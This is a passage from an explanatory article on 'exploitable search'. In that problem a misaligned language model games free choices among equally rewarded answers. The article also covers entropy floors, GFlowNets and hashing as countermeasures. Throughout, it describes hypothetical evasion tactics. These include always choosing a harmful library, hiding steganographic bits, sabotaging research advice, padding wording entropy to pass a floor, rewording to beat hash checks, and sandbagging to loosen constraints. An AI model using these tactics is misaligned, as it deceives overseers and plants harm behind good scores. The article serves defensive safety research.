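# Varied wording, fixed choice: surface entropy and semantic entropy in randomization requirements for language models

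## Free choices among acceptable answers and the case for randomness

In AI safety, a randomization requirement is a rule that a language model's choice among acceptable answers must be random to a stated degree. An answer is acceptable if it scores near the top on whatever reward or check the model's overseer can apply. Many requests have a large number of acceptable answers, and the overseer usually has no preference among them. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could use that freedom to serve an objective hidden from the overseer.

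Randomness is usually measured as entropy, in bits, and an entropy floor is a randomization requirement that sets a minimum number of bits. Whether such a rule constrains anything that matters depends on whether the entropy is measured over the words of an answer or over what the answer commits to.

### Four libraries and a favourite

Suppose a coding assistant is asked to write a program that extracts dates from documents. Four libraries (packages of ready-made code), A, B, C and D, would work equally well. The overseer runs a set of tests, and a program built on any of the four would pass.

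Suppose that library D serves the model's hidden objective, perhaps because D's update mechanism offers a way into every machine that runs it. The model answers a thousand such requests and builds on D every time. The harm comes from the combined effect of these choices. All the programs work, any one of them would look reasonable to a reviewer, and their average score is the same as that of a model that picks its library at random.

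A reviewer who compared all thousand programs would notice how often D appears. But this is weak evidence of anything sinister, because models have habits, as programmers do, and D may have been common in the training data. A model could also make the pattern harder to notice by choosing D only when the request comes from a bank, or by serving its objective through default settings and the order of operations, which nobody counts.

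Research leaves at least as much room for judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that even tasks that look clear-cut involve many judgement calls. Their example is automated red teaming, in which an AI system probes a model for bad behaviour. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what happens and how to present the results. If a model makes these decisions, each one can be defensible even though all of them are biased in the same direction.

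### The exploitable search problem

Pfau and Irving (2025), then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), named and formalized this difficulty in *Unexploitable search*. Their "exploitable search problem" concerns under-specified tasks on which no single failure would be a catastrophe. They argue that a misaligned AI can get away with optimizing for objectives that span many queries on such tasks. It might select correct solutions that create openings for later attacks, or solutions that hide messages in ordinary-looking output (steganography).

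The formal version needs only a few ingredients. Let X be the set of inputs and Y the set of outputs. A known reward R(x, y) gives each output y a score between 0 and 1 for the input x. An agent A returns an output A(x) for each input, and if inputs arrive according to some distribution μ, the agent's average reward is

E[R(x, A(x))], with x drawn from μ.

Finding the best possible output for every input is usually infeasible, so Pfau and Irving use an agent A* with near-optimal average reward as their benchmark. The suspect agent must come within some small ε of that reward. This condition excludes the easy case of a model that does harm by performing poorly, leaving only the harm a model can do while performing well.

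The agent may have either of two aims.

- *A secret reward.* There is some other function S(x, y) that the agent would like to make large. In the library example, S is 1 when the program uses D and 0 otherwise.
- *An information channel.* The agent would like its choice of output to carry extra bits z, independent of the input, that a receiver can later read back. The receiver might be another copy of the same model.

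A choice among four interchangeable libraries can carry two bits per answer if A stands for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. A thousand answers then carry 2,000 bits, enough for 250 characters of plain text. The general measure is Shannon's channel capacity, the largest number of bits per use that a receiver can reliably recover.

As Pfau and Irving say, the secret reward matters more for alignment, but its definition refers to an object, S, that no overseer can inspect. The channel definition does not refer to S. They connect the two in a single remark that an agent unable to use its choice as a high-capacity channel will have difficulty optimizing other functions through that choice. Blocking the channel therefore roughly blocks the secret reward.

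An example can fill in the reasoning that the remark leaves out. Suppose the model could pursue any of four secret rewards, each favouring a different library, and picks the library its reward favours. Anyone who sees the choice can tell which reward the model is pursuing, so the choice conveys two bits. More generally, the ability to optimize K different secret rewards, each with its own recognizable best answer, amounts to a channel of log₂ K bits, so a rule that closes the channel removes the ability.

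The link between the two aims holds only if the rule limits what any model could do with the choice, including models that favour other options. A model that always picks D, regardless of z, transmits nothing in Shannon's sense because its output never varies, yet it scores perfectly on the secret reward that favours D. So it would be no use to show that little information flows out of one model with one fixed objective. The identity of the hidden objective has to count as part of z.

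Pfau and Irving then ask whether there is a training game whose approximate equilibria (outcomes in which no player can gain much by changing strategy) block one aim or the other while average reward stays about as high as before. Their candidate is a game in which one player must produce outputs without seeing the classifier an opponent has chosen to judge them.

### Why better oversight leaves the problem in place

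Much alignment research aims at scalable oversight, which means rewarding AI systems correctly on work that people cannot efficiently judge. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If such a method succeeded completely, each answer would be good, but the systems would still have free choices among good answers.

UK AISI's Alignment Team (2025) explains in its research agenda that guarantees based on learning theory are usually for a success rate of 1−ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. Standard theory treats the failures as scattered at random over the data, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls where they fall. If ε is 0.1 per cent, a million answers contain a thousand failures, which would be far more dangerous if they were all in security-critical code than if they were scattered at random.

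Exploitable search would still be possible if ε were zero, because it requires only ties between acceptable answers, not failures. Such ties are common, and the team expects the number of valid solutions to an open-ended task to grow exponentially with the length of the input. The capacity for hidden bits scales with the logarithm of the number of options, so it would grow roughly in proportion to input length.

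Where a single failure would be catastrophic, Pfau and Irving think that any guarantee strong enough to exclude every vulnerability would probably also rule out exploitable search. They also note an overlap with MONA, a training method for preventing multi-step reward hacking. MONA uses myopic reward, which credits each step without regard to where later steps lead, and so removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. MONA seems less suited to a model that already has a hidden objective and finds several equally rewarded ways to act on it.

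An overseer could tell the model always to use library A. That works for libraries, but with a few hundred lines of code or a research plan, the overseer usually cannot list the free choices. Requiring the model to choose randomly demands less of the overseer, who does not have to decide which acceptable answer is best or guess what the hidden objective might be. If the model must choose evenly among the four libraries, D appears in about 250 of the thousand programs, as often as it would if the model had no objective that favored D.

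That is still 250 programs. Randomization can only reduce harm to its base rate among acceptable answers, so the case for it is strongest where harmful acceptable answers are rare. If half of the acceptable answers to a request were harmful, choosing evenly among them would do harm half the time. A commenter on Pfau and Irving's post defends the assumption that harmful answers are rare. The commenter expects that ideal sampling in proportion to reward would give good outputs nearly all the time, but presents this as an intuition about the makeup of the solution space.

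### Is it just sandbagging?

Pfau and Irving's main illustration is research sabotage. Researchers ask an AI for open-ended advice on which experiments to prioritize. A deceptive AI gives sound but incomplete advice, systematically leaving out things the researchers have overlooked.

One commenter objected that this is ordinary sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. So long as the overseer can recognize the overlooked problem on reading about it, they will prefer advice that mentions it to advice that does not, and developers can always build such pairwise comparisons into the reward. The commenter concluded that the deceptive advice was never near the maximum reward. In the commenter's view, the central case of harm at near-maximal reward is an output that does well on everything anyone can check while very subtly pursuing a side objective, such as adding a security vulnerability,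 persuading the reader of something unrelated, or tilting an experiment towards the wrong conclusion.

The commenter went further, arguing that if a person could recognize the flaw once somebody pointed it out, debate or critique reduces the problem to exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying its best answers during training so that training cannot reinforce them. The only exceptions would be flaws too subtle for a person to recognize even with the best possible explanation.

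According to the reply, research sabotage can differ from sandbagging in two ways. First, a malicious solution may be easy for a model to find even when an argument that would expose it to a human is hard to find. Randomization could still help, because a model can be forced to spread its choices over distinct solutions without anyone explaining what is wrong with any of them. Second, sabotage can unfold over many steps, and overseers who could spot any single catastrophic act may miss a set-up spread over k innocuous ones, particularly if the reviewer of one step cannot see the others.

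Randomness helps most against plans of that second sort. Suppose a plan works only if five separate programs, which must later work together, all use library D. A model that is free to choose can pick D every time. If each program's library is instead drawn independently from four equally likely options, the chance that all five get D is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

The commenter accepted that research sabotage can go beyond sandbagging but maintained that the example as written does not, and this narrower claim looks right. In a footnote, Pfau and Irving defend the example by arguing that sandbagging usually means scoring below what a well-defined reward allows, whereas their deceptive adviser scores highly. But the adviser scores highly only because the reward is too coarse to distinguish full advice from partial advice. Under a finer reward, the same partial advice would score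 lower and count as underperformance. The library case avoids this problem because an overseer comparing the four programs side by side has no reason to prefer any of them. Which answers are acceptable always depends on the check used, and a better check leaves fewer of them.

### Measuring the randomness of a choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a request. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that use the same library gives a distribution over libraries.

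Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. Four equally likely libraries give H = 2 bits. A model that always picks D has an entropy of 0. If D has probability 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, much closer to a fixed choice than to an even one.

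Pfau and Irving ask for "the right kind of randomness", and the information channel shows why the qualification is necessary. Suppose the model encrypts a message and spells it out through its choice of library. Over a thousand answers the four libraries appear about equally often, so a tally suggests the full 2 bits of entropy. Someone who holds the message and the key can predict every choice. The information that the choice Y carries about z is the difference between two entropies,

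I(z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | z),

where H(Y | z) is the entropy that remains for an observer who already has z. With the encrypted message this is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and the channel is running at full capacity. If the choice stays even whatever z is, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0 and the channel is closed. A useful requirement therefore has to apply to the distribution the model computes for a single request, given everything the model has to go on. Even frequencies over many answers are not enough.

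Sometimes the comparison of interest is with a reference distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P gives more probability to options that are unlikely under Q. A model that always picks D is 2 bits away from an even reference over four libraries, and the 97 per cent model is about 1.76 bits away. When the reference is even over n options, KL divergence and entropy add up to log₂ n, so setting a maximum for one sets a minimum for the other. When the reference is uneven, their sum is no longer fixed. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so the order of the distributions matters.

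### Training a model to spread its choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. If all four libraries earn 0.9, a model that always picks D earns the same reward as one that spreads its choices, so the training doesn't push towards either behavior.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a model for spreading probability across answers. The model maximizes the average of its reward R, plus α times its entropy H, where the constant α sets how much one bit of entropy is worth in reward. For a single choice, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to 2^(R/α), so tied answers are equally likely. If α is 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 below the top is half as likely as a top answer.

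KL-regularized reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model departs from a reference, often the model as it was before this stage of training. Equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had relative to each other in the reference, so if the reference already favoured D, the trained model will too.

GFlowNets (generative flow networks) are trained to sample solutions in proportion to their reward. If a clumsy fifth solution with a reward of 0.3 is added to the four libraries at 0.9, a perfectly trained GFlowNet returns each of the four about 23 per cent of the time and the fifth about 8 per cent. Average reward drops from 0.9 to roughly 0.85. A long tail of mediocre solutions would lower it further, so staying within ε of A* requires a reward that drops steeply for solutions worse than the best.

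Pfau and Irving say that exploitable search is mitigated at the optimum of the GFlowNet objective, because outputs sampled in proportion to reward cannot carry hidden information. They don't base a safety argument on this, because they expect that computing maximum-entropy policies will be intractable in most cases. A real model will therefore fall short of the optimum, and the optimum's properties are weak evidence of how it will behave. Such a model can also raise its entropy without becoming safer, for example by varying its variable names.

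### Where the research stands

UK AISI has listed the problem as open since May 2025. Its Alignment Team's agenda includes the problem twice, as a theoretical task of formalizing unexploitable search and as an empirical task of testing candidate methods on datasets that pair a task with a hidden adversarial objective. In August 2025 the problem reappeared among the research areas of the Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI runs. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the page for one of those areas, lists it under questions on which the institute was "not aware of prior work". The requested work includes a simple benchmark task that would reveal the failure, a protocol in which one team attacks proposed solutions and another defends them, and tests of GFlowNets, maximum-entropy training, KL-regularized training and games that reward diversity.

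One commenter on the original post suggests using the proposed game to train a model that has learned to write vulnerable code by imitating examples. The commenter would be persuaded if the model's rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples. Pfau and Irving promised a possible evaluation protocol and datasets "soon".

The wider programme's fund made its first awards on 20 February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them, none of which is about exploitable search. The closest is a Stanford project on an optimizer whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, but that distribution governs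 which solution training reaches, not how a trained model chooses among answers. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

The two people most closely associated with the problem have since moved on to other work. With Bowkis and Buhl, they wrote the 2026 paper on automated alignment, which explicitly sets research sabotage aside and covers what goes wrong when AI researchers are not scheming. In June 2026 they were among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research that launched under the name Sequent. Its announcement lists its interests as scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of model personas. The announcement does not mention unexploitable search, though it would fit under more than one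 of these.

No head-to-head test of the candidate methods seems to have appeared by October 2026, though a commenter under the 2025 post points to some early experiments on a related idea, a KL penalty relative to human behaviour. Pfau's public list of forum posts, which runs to 10 June 2026, includes no title that mentions results on the problem. The proposal to randomize still rests mainly on theoretical argument.

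## How varied wording can satisfy an entropy requirement while the choice stays fixed

*Unexploitable search* gives variable names as an example of entropy that adds no safety. Variable names are labels that a programmer invents for stored values. One program may call the date it extracts "date" and another may call it "d", but both run identically. A model can therefore vary its output by randomizing these names while still building every program on library D.

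### Splitting the entropy of a string

Let Y be the full text of a program and C the library it uses. Anyone who reads Y can see which library it uses, so Y leaves no uncertainty about C, and H(C | Y) = 0. By the chain rule of information theory, the joint entropy H(Y, C) equals H(Y) + H(C | Y). It also equals H(C) + H(Y | C). Since H(C | Y) is zero,

H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y | C).

The surface entropy H(Y) counts every wording as a separate outcome, while the semantic entropy H(C) counts all wordings of one meaning as one outcome. Surface entropy is the sum of semantic entropy and the wording entropy H(Y | C), which is the average entropy over wordings for a given choice. A minimum on surface entropy applies only to this sum, so a bit of wording entropy counts towards it as much as a bit of semantic entropy.

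The same identity holds for any property that the string determines. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper on how models represent text, applies it to length. The entropy of a token sequence is the entropy of its length plus the entropy of sequences of a given length, averaged over lengths. So a model can also add entropy by randomly varying the length of its programs, for instance with blank lines.

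Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, build a theory of communication on this kind of function. Their "synonymous mapping" divides all possible messages into sets of synonyms, and they prove that the entropy over sets never exceeds the entropy over messages. The difference between the two is the wording entropy. In their example, six messages have probabilities 0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The two messages at 0.15 are synonyms, and so are the two at 0.1, which leaves four meanings with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is 2.471 bits over messages and 1.971 bits over meanings. They differ by half a bit because half the time the message belongs to a pair of equally likely synonyms, and choosing between the two adds one bit.

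Niu and Zhang want to save that half-bit, since a sender who cares only about meaning need not transmit it. This is a problem for an overseer, because a model can add bits that don't affect meaning, and these count towards an entropy floor without changing what the model does.

The gap between varied wording and fixed meaning can also occur between meaning and purpose. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) extends Niu and Zhang's framework by treating a message's purpose as a function of its meaning, so the entropy over purposes is at most the entropy over meanings. If all four libraries fetched their updates from one server, and the hidden objective depended only on that server, varying the library would affect the objective no more than varying the names.

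### Sixty bits out of sixty-two

Suppose the date-extraction program has 20 variables, each with 8 suitable names. A model that picks each name uniformly and independently gets log₂ 8 = 3 bits per variable, or 60 bits in all. Choosing uniformly among the four libraries adds 2 bits. The maximum surface entropy is therefore 62 bits, corresponding to 2⁶² acceptable strings.

A model that always uses D but varies its names as much as possible reaches 60 of those 62 bits, or 96.8 per cent. If the overseer requires 95 per cent of the maximum, or 58.9 bits, the model passes with 1.1 bits to spare. If the overseer requires 99 per cent, or 61.38 bits, at least 1.38 bits must come from the model's choice of library, because names supply at most 60.

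A model has those 1.38 bits of semantic entropy if it uses D in 69 per cent of its programs and each of the other libraries in about 10 per cent. So even a floor at 99 per cent allows D to appear nearly three times as often as it would under an even choice.

Some models also fail the floor when they should pass. Niu and Zhang show that semantic entropy is at its maximum whenever the meanings are equally likely, however the model distributes probability among the wordings of each. For example, a model could choose each library with equal probability but write every program in one house style, with the same 20 names. Its choice of library would be as random as possible, but its surface entropy would be 2 bits out of a possible 62.

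In practice, nobody would know that the maximum is 62 bits. An overseer might measure a trusted model's entropy and require other models to match it. Suppose the trusted model has only 1 bit of entropy per name and chooses evenly among the libraries, for a total of 22 bits. A model that always uses D can match that total by raising the entropy of each name from 1 bit to 1.1. Somebody reading the programs would be unlikely to notice the difference.

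This can happen without any planning by the model. Maximum-entropy training adds a reward of α per bit, so a model that always uses D and has fully varied its names already gets 60α out of a possible 62α. Getting the last 2α requires using the other libraries too. If the model gives A, B and C a combined probability of one in a million, a run of 100,000 training programs will probably contain none of them, and a method that learns only from samples cannot reinforce a choice that is never sampled. Some methods instead calculate the entropy at each token exactly. But their updates to an option shrink roughly in proportion to its probability, so a library that is almost never used comes back slowly. Alternative names are easier to reinforce if the model already uses them occasionally.

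### Longer outputs

Let s be the largest possible semantic entropy and w the largest possible wording entropy, both in bits. If total entropy must be at least a fraction f of the maximum, s + w, then semantic entropy must be at least f(s + w) − w. The requirement therefore forces some semantic entropy only when f exceeds w/(s + w). With a single choice among four libraries, s stays at 2 while w grows with the program's length.

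| Variable names | Wording entropy (bits) | Maximum surface entropy (bits) | Share reached by always using D | Semantic entropy forced by a 99% floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 88.2% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 60 | 62 | 96.8% | 1.38 |
| 66 | 198 | 200 | 99.0% | 0 |
| 200 | 600 | 602 | 99.67% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,002 | 99.97% | 0 |

A floor that constrains the choice of library in a short script therefore has no effect on that choice in a program with 66 or more variables. A program's entropy depends on how predictable its text is as well as on its length. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* states that independent symbols add a constant amount of entropy per position, while repetition can add almost none. Every new variable name or freely worded comment adds entropy, but the second appearance of a name adds none because it is predictable from the first.

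Under a floor on total entropy, a longer program leaves more slack for fixing a choice, even if the number of substantive choices grows with its length. Suppose that every stretch of code with 20 names also contains one four-way choice that matters. Wording then accounts for 96.8 per cent of the maximum entropy at any length. Four such stretches have a maximum of 248 bits, so a 99 per cent floor leaves 2.48 bits of slack, which is more than the 2 bits needed to fix one choice completely. The model can fix the one choice that serves its hidden objective and randomize the other three. With 40 stretches, the slack is 24.8 bits, enough to fix twelve choices.

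Stating the floor as a permitted shortfall from the maximum would avoid this. If surface entropy must come within half a bit of its maximum, semantic entropy must also come within half a bit of its own, whatever the length, because wording entropy cannot exceed what the available wordings allow once the model chooses evenly. The condition that the model chooses evenly matters more than it seems to, as the next example will show. The rule is also hard to apply, because the overseer would have to measure thousands of bits to within half a bit and know the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of acceptable strings. Anyone can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the number of tokens by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* notes that only a uniform distribution over all strings attains it, and almost all of those strings are gibberish.

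### Eighty to twenty

In a simpler case, two choices are equally rewarded, but choice A has 8 acceptable wordings and choice B has 2. Surface entropy is highest when all ten wordings are equally likely, so a model trained to the optimum picks A 80 per cent of the time.

An even split between A and B would score lower. The figures below hold if the model varies its wording evenly within each choice.

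| Policy | Semantic entropy (bits) | Wording entropy (bits) | Surface entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B 20% | 0.72 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always A | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A model that splits its choices evenly and a model that always picks A both have a surface entropy of 3 bits, so an overseer who looked only at surface entropy could not tell them apart. The permitted-shortfall rule has the same problem. A model that chooses evenly falls a third of a bit short of the maximum here, and would fall further short if the numbers of wordings differed more. Whenever those numbers differ, a model can approach the maximum surface entropy only by approaching the skewed distribution, whatever that distribution's semantic entropy is.

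In general, maximizing surface entropy gives each of several equally rewarded choices a probability proportional to its number of wordings. That number depends on the vocabulary, naming conventions, any length limit and how strict the check is, not on the model's aims. Two models with opposite hidden objectives, both trained to the exact optimum, would each pick A 80 per cent of the time. Knowing a model's objective would therefore not help predict its choice, and the choice carries no hidden message, as Pfau and Irving claim for the optimum.

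The skew does change how often harm occurs, because under a surface requirement the base rate of harm is the share of strings that contain the harmful choice. If A is the harmful choice, the rate is 80 per cent instead of the 50 per cent an even choice would give. The imbalance can be far larger. Suppose library D needs more set-up code than the others, with ten extra variables that each have 8 possible names. Programs that use D then have about a billion (8¹⁰) times as many wordings as programs that use A. A perfectly optimized model with no hidden objective would use D almost every time.

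If D needed ten fewer variables, it would almost never appear, so the skew could as easily prevent harm as cause it. There is some reason to worry that it would cause harm, because longer programs have more possible wordings and also more places to hide a vulnerability. Outsiders could also exploit the skew. The maintainers of D could give each of its functions several interchangeable names, and every alias would multiply the number of programs that use D. A requirement meant to make the model's choice neutral would then favour whichever library had the most aliases.

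### Redundant actions

Researchers encountered this mismatch years earlier in reinforcement learning, where an agent in a simulated world takes an action in one state and moves to a next state. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) distinguish action entropy, which measures how varied the agent's actions are, from transition entropy, which measures how varied the next states are.

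In their smallest example, actions a₀ and a₁ both lead to state s₁, and a third action, a₂, leads to s₂. An agent that picks each action equally often has the maximum action entropy, 1.58 bits, but it ends up in s₁ two-thirds of the time, so its transition entropy is only 0.92 bits. To reach the maximum transition entropy of 1 bit, it must take a₂ half the time, but it can divide the other half between a₀ and a₁ in any way.

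Maximum-entropy training pays an agent a bonus of −log π(a|s) for taking action a in state s, where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy gives to that action. Rare actions earn more. Baram and colleagues replace this with a bonus for reaching rare next states and show that the new bonus has two parts:

g(s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) + KL(P(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, π)).

The entropy H(s′ | s, a) measures the randomness in the environment that remains after the agent has acted, which the agent cannot control. The KL divergence, which Baram and colleagues call the action redundancy term, compares where action a leads with where the policy leads on average. It is small when the agent would probably have ended up in the same place anyway.

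In a deterministic world the entropy term vanishes and the bonus becomes

g(s, a) = −log(π(a|s) + η(s, a)),

where η(s, a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. For the agent that picks evenly among three actions, the ordinary bonus is 1.58 bits for each of them. The corrected bonus is still 1.58 bits for a₂ but only 0.58 for a₀ and a₁, so training shifts probability towards a₂. The programs work the same way if strings take the place of actions and libraries the place of next states. For a model that always uses D, π + η adds up the probabilities of all programs built on D, which comes to 1. The corrected bonus is zero however varied the names are, whereas the ordinary one averages 60 bits.

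Baram and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a world of four rooms. The agent starts at the bottom right and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the top left. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. The agent can move up, left, down or right, but the list of actions contains n copies of "Right". With 35 copies, an agent that picks uniformly at random from the list moves right, away from the goal, about 92 per cent of the time. As n grew, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy method, stopped reaching the goal and wandered near its starting point. SAC with the corrected bonus reached the goal, and its policy over the listed actions was far from uniform.

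They planted the copies on purpose, and nothing in the experiment had a hidden objective. But the agent's difficulty came from the list alone, as the 80/20 skew comes from language alone. In their tests on simulated robots, the correction helped considerably when reward was sparse, meaning the robot earned nothing until it had travelled some minimum distance. It made little difference when reward arrived at every step. Exploitable search resembles the sparse case more closely because it depends on ties in reward.

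Applying the correction requires knowing which actions are redundant. Baram and colleagues train a second network to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after a step. If the agent moved one square to the right, those states are the same whichever copy of "Right" the agent used, so the network spreads its probability over all the copies. Actions that share probability in this way are redundant.

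This correction fails on text because a language model's state is the text so far, and two different tokens always produce two different texts. No action is redundant, so η is zero throughout and the corrected bonus reduces to ordinary token entropy. Baram and colleagues prove this for any deterministic environment in which each action leads to a different next state. The correction would work only if the state were defined to leave out variable names, for example as the list of libraries a program loads or a record of what it does when it runs. A network would fail to predict the names from that record, and this failure would mark them as redundant.

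### Equivalent actions in GFlowNets

GFlowNets, which aim to sample solutions in proportion to their reward, were first developed to correct a skew of this kind. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Bengio, Jain and colleagues wanted to generate molecules piece by piece, but the same molecule can be assembled in many orders. They proved that a method that treats each order as a separate outcome samples a molecule x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where R(x) is the reward and n(x) is the number of orders that produce x. If two molecules have equal rewards and n is 8 for one and 2 for the other, this gives the 80/20 split. They add that the problem can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so that large molecules dominate merely because they can be assembled in more orders.

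A GFlowNet avoids this by matching the total probability of reaching a molecule, summed over all routes, to the reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and GFlowNets behave equivalently when only one path leads to each outcome, and differ when several do. A model that writes from left to right can build each token sequence in only one way, so if the outcomes are strings, a GFlowNet has no routes to merge and reproduces the 80/20 skew. Bengio and colleagues mention a version of this problem with SMILES, the standard text notation for molecules, which allows several descriptions of one molecule.

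GFlowNets have a skew of their own even on molecules, which programs represent as graphs, or sets of nodes with connections between them. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph to which a model can attach a new node at any of three places with the same result. Training treated these as three different actions, which made the flow of probability into the new graph three times too large. The remedy is to recognize equivalent actions and add up their probabilities.

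Checking exactly whether two actions lead to the same graph takes a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues compared fingerprints that take less and should match whenever the graphs are the same. On about 2.5 million cases, with graphs of at most seven nodes, a fingerprint based on random walks was wrong 60 per cent of the time. When they combined it with features of the graph's edges, it was wrong in 38 cases. Another combination made no errors but took more than twice as long. They could count every mistake because "the same graph" has an exact mathematical definition. Programs and research plans have no comparable definition, so methods that cluster answers by meaning must rely on a judgement of similarity.

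In *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) showed how to correct the skew without comparing actions at every step. They found that the skew depends on a graph's symmetries, the ways of renumbering its nodes that leave every connection in place. A model that builds graphs node by node produces symmetric graphs too rarely, by a factor equal to the number of symmetries. Multiplying each finished graph's reward by that number cancels the error.

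Their simplest test starts with six unconnected nodes. The model adds connections and can stop at any point, and every connected graph earns a reward of 1. There are 112 such graphs, so a correct model should produce each with probability 1/112. The uncorrected model's probabilities instead clustered according to how many distinct numberings each graph has. A graph with no symmetry has 720, and the graph in which every node connects to every other has one, so in theory the uncorrected model should produce the first 720 times as often as the second. With the correction, the probabilities became uniform. The models also learn to estimate the total reward, which should be 112. The corrected model's estimate was 112, and the uncorrected model's was 26,706. The 112 graphs have 26,704 distinct numberings in total, so the uncorrected model had in effect counted numberings, much as surface entropy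 counts wordings.

In a second experiment, a model assembled molecules from ready-made fragments. The skew ran the other way, towards symmetric fragments, because they offer more equivalent places to attach the next piece. In 5,000 sampled molecules, the uncorrected model used cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, 5,220 times, while the corrected model used it 1,042 times. The overall diversity score for the molecules rose only from 0.877 to 0.879. A general measure of variety can therefore miss a fivefold preference for one component, so an overseer who relies on such a measure may fail to detect a favourite library.

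Kim and colleagues also warn that evaluation can miss this bias when the same uncorrected counting is used both to train a model and to estimate how likely it is to produce each graph. The estimates can still rise and fall with reward as they should, even though the model's samples are biased. An auditor who counts strings could make the same mistake if the model's training also counted strings.

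The matching correction for text would divide each string's reward by the number of wordings that express the same choice. Each of A's 8 strings would get one eighth of the reward and each of B's 2 strings one half, so the model would pick A and B equally often. The calculation is quick for graphs, where Kim and colleagues noticed no significant delay, but nobody can count the acceptable wordings of a research plan.

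Dividing the reward would also leave the original loophole open, because the target distribution would still require even variation in wording. A model could therefore still make most of its progress toward that distribution by varying names. Baram and colleagues' bonus avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability of the whole class, not on variety within it.

### Hashing the answer

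Theoretical computer scientists have a way to impose randomness without measuring entropy. It uses a hash function, which converts a text into a short string of bits that looks random. Changing one character of the text usually changes the hash completely. The overseer draws a random hash function that outputs k bits and accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros, so about one string in 2ᵏ passes. As Pfau and Irving describe the method, the overseer raises k until average reward drops, and the value of k at that point measures how many ways there are to earn the best reward. In the library example, which has 2⁶² acceptable strings, average reward would drop at around k = 62.

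UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another page of research problems from the Alignment Project, points out that if the text of an answer is hashed, the model only has to keep rewording until the solution it wants passes. Suppose k is 10, so one string in 1,024 passes. The model writes its program with library D, renames a variable, checks the hash and tries again, and after about a thousand attempts it has one that passes. The hash removes 10 bits of the model's freedom, all from the wording, and some 2⁵⁰ programs built on D still pass.

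Raising k begins to restrict the choice of library only around k = 60, when almost all the variation in wording is gone. At that value, an average of one program built on D survives, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. But the model would then have to search through about 2⁶⁰ strings, or 10¹⁸, to find any program that passes.

Pfau and Irving reject the method because of that difficulty, which is separate from UK AISI's objection. They know of no efficient way to satisfy a hash constraint when k is large, and they expect that k might run into the thousands or higher. A model hiding vulnerabilities in hundreds of lines of code can vary whitespace and comments as well as names. Together, the two objections leave very little room for a hash of the text, because at any k small enough for the model to satisfy, it can return to D by rewording its output.

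UK AISI concludes that the overseer has to isolate the key elements of the answer and restrict those. This is easy to do for the library. If the overseer draws a new two-bit hash for each request and applies it only to the library's name, D passes a quarter of the time, and renaming variables doesn't change its hash. The choice is still uneven, because in about 32 per cent of draws no library passes and the overseer has to draw again, while in some others D passes along with a rival and the model is free to choose D. A model that uses D whenever it can would do so in about 37 per cent of its programs, compared with 25 per cent under an even draw and 100 per cent with no constraint. The scheme works because somebody has already decided that the library is what matters, and it doesn't restrict a model that pursues its objective through default settings.

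UK AISI also asks for restrictions that resist sandbagging, since a model could otherwise exploit the procedure for choosing k. The overseer tightens the constraint until performance drops and takes the drop as a sign that no good answers remain. But a model can cause the drop deliberately by writing faulty programs whenever the hash rules out D. The overseer may then conclude that only D works and loosen the constraint.

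## Semantic entropy: measuring variation in meaning

A hash of the library's name resists rewording because anyone can look up which library a program loads. For most answers, an overseer would first need a way to sort texts by their meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, developed one for a different purpose, to detect when a language model's answer to a factual question is unreliable. A model that gives the capital of France as "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half is sure of the answer, while a model that alternates between "Paris" and "Rome" is unsure. Entropy over strings can be the same in both cases, so Kuhn and colleagues computed entropy over meanings instead and called it semantic entropy.

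### From sampled answers to bits

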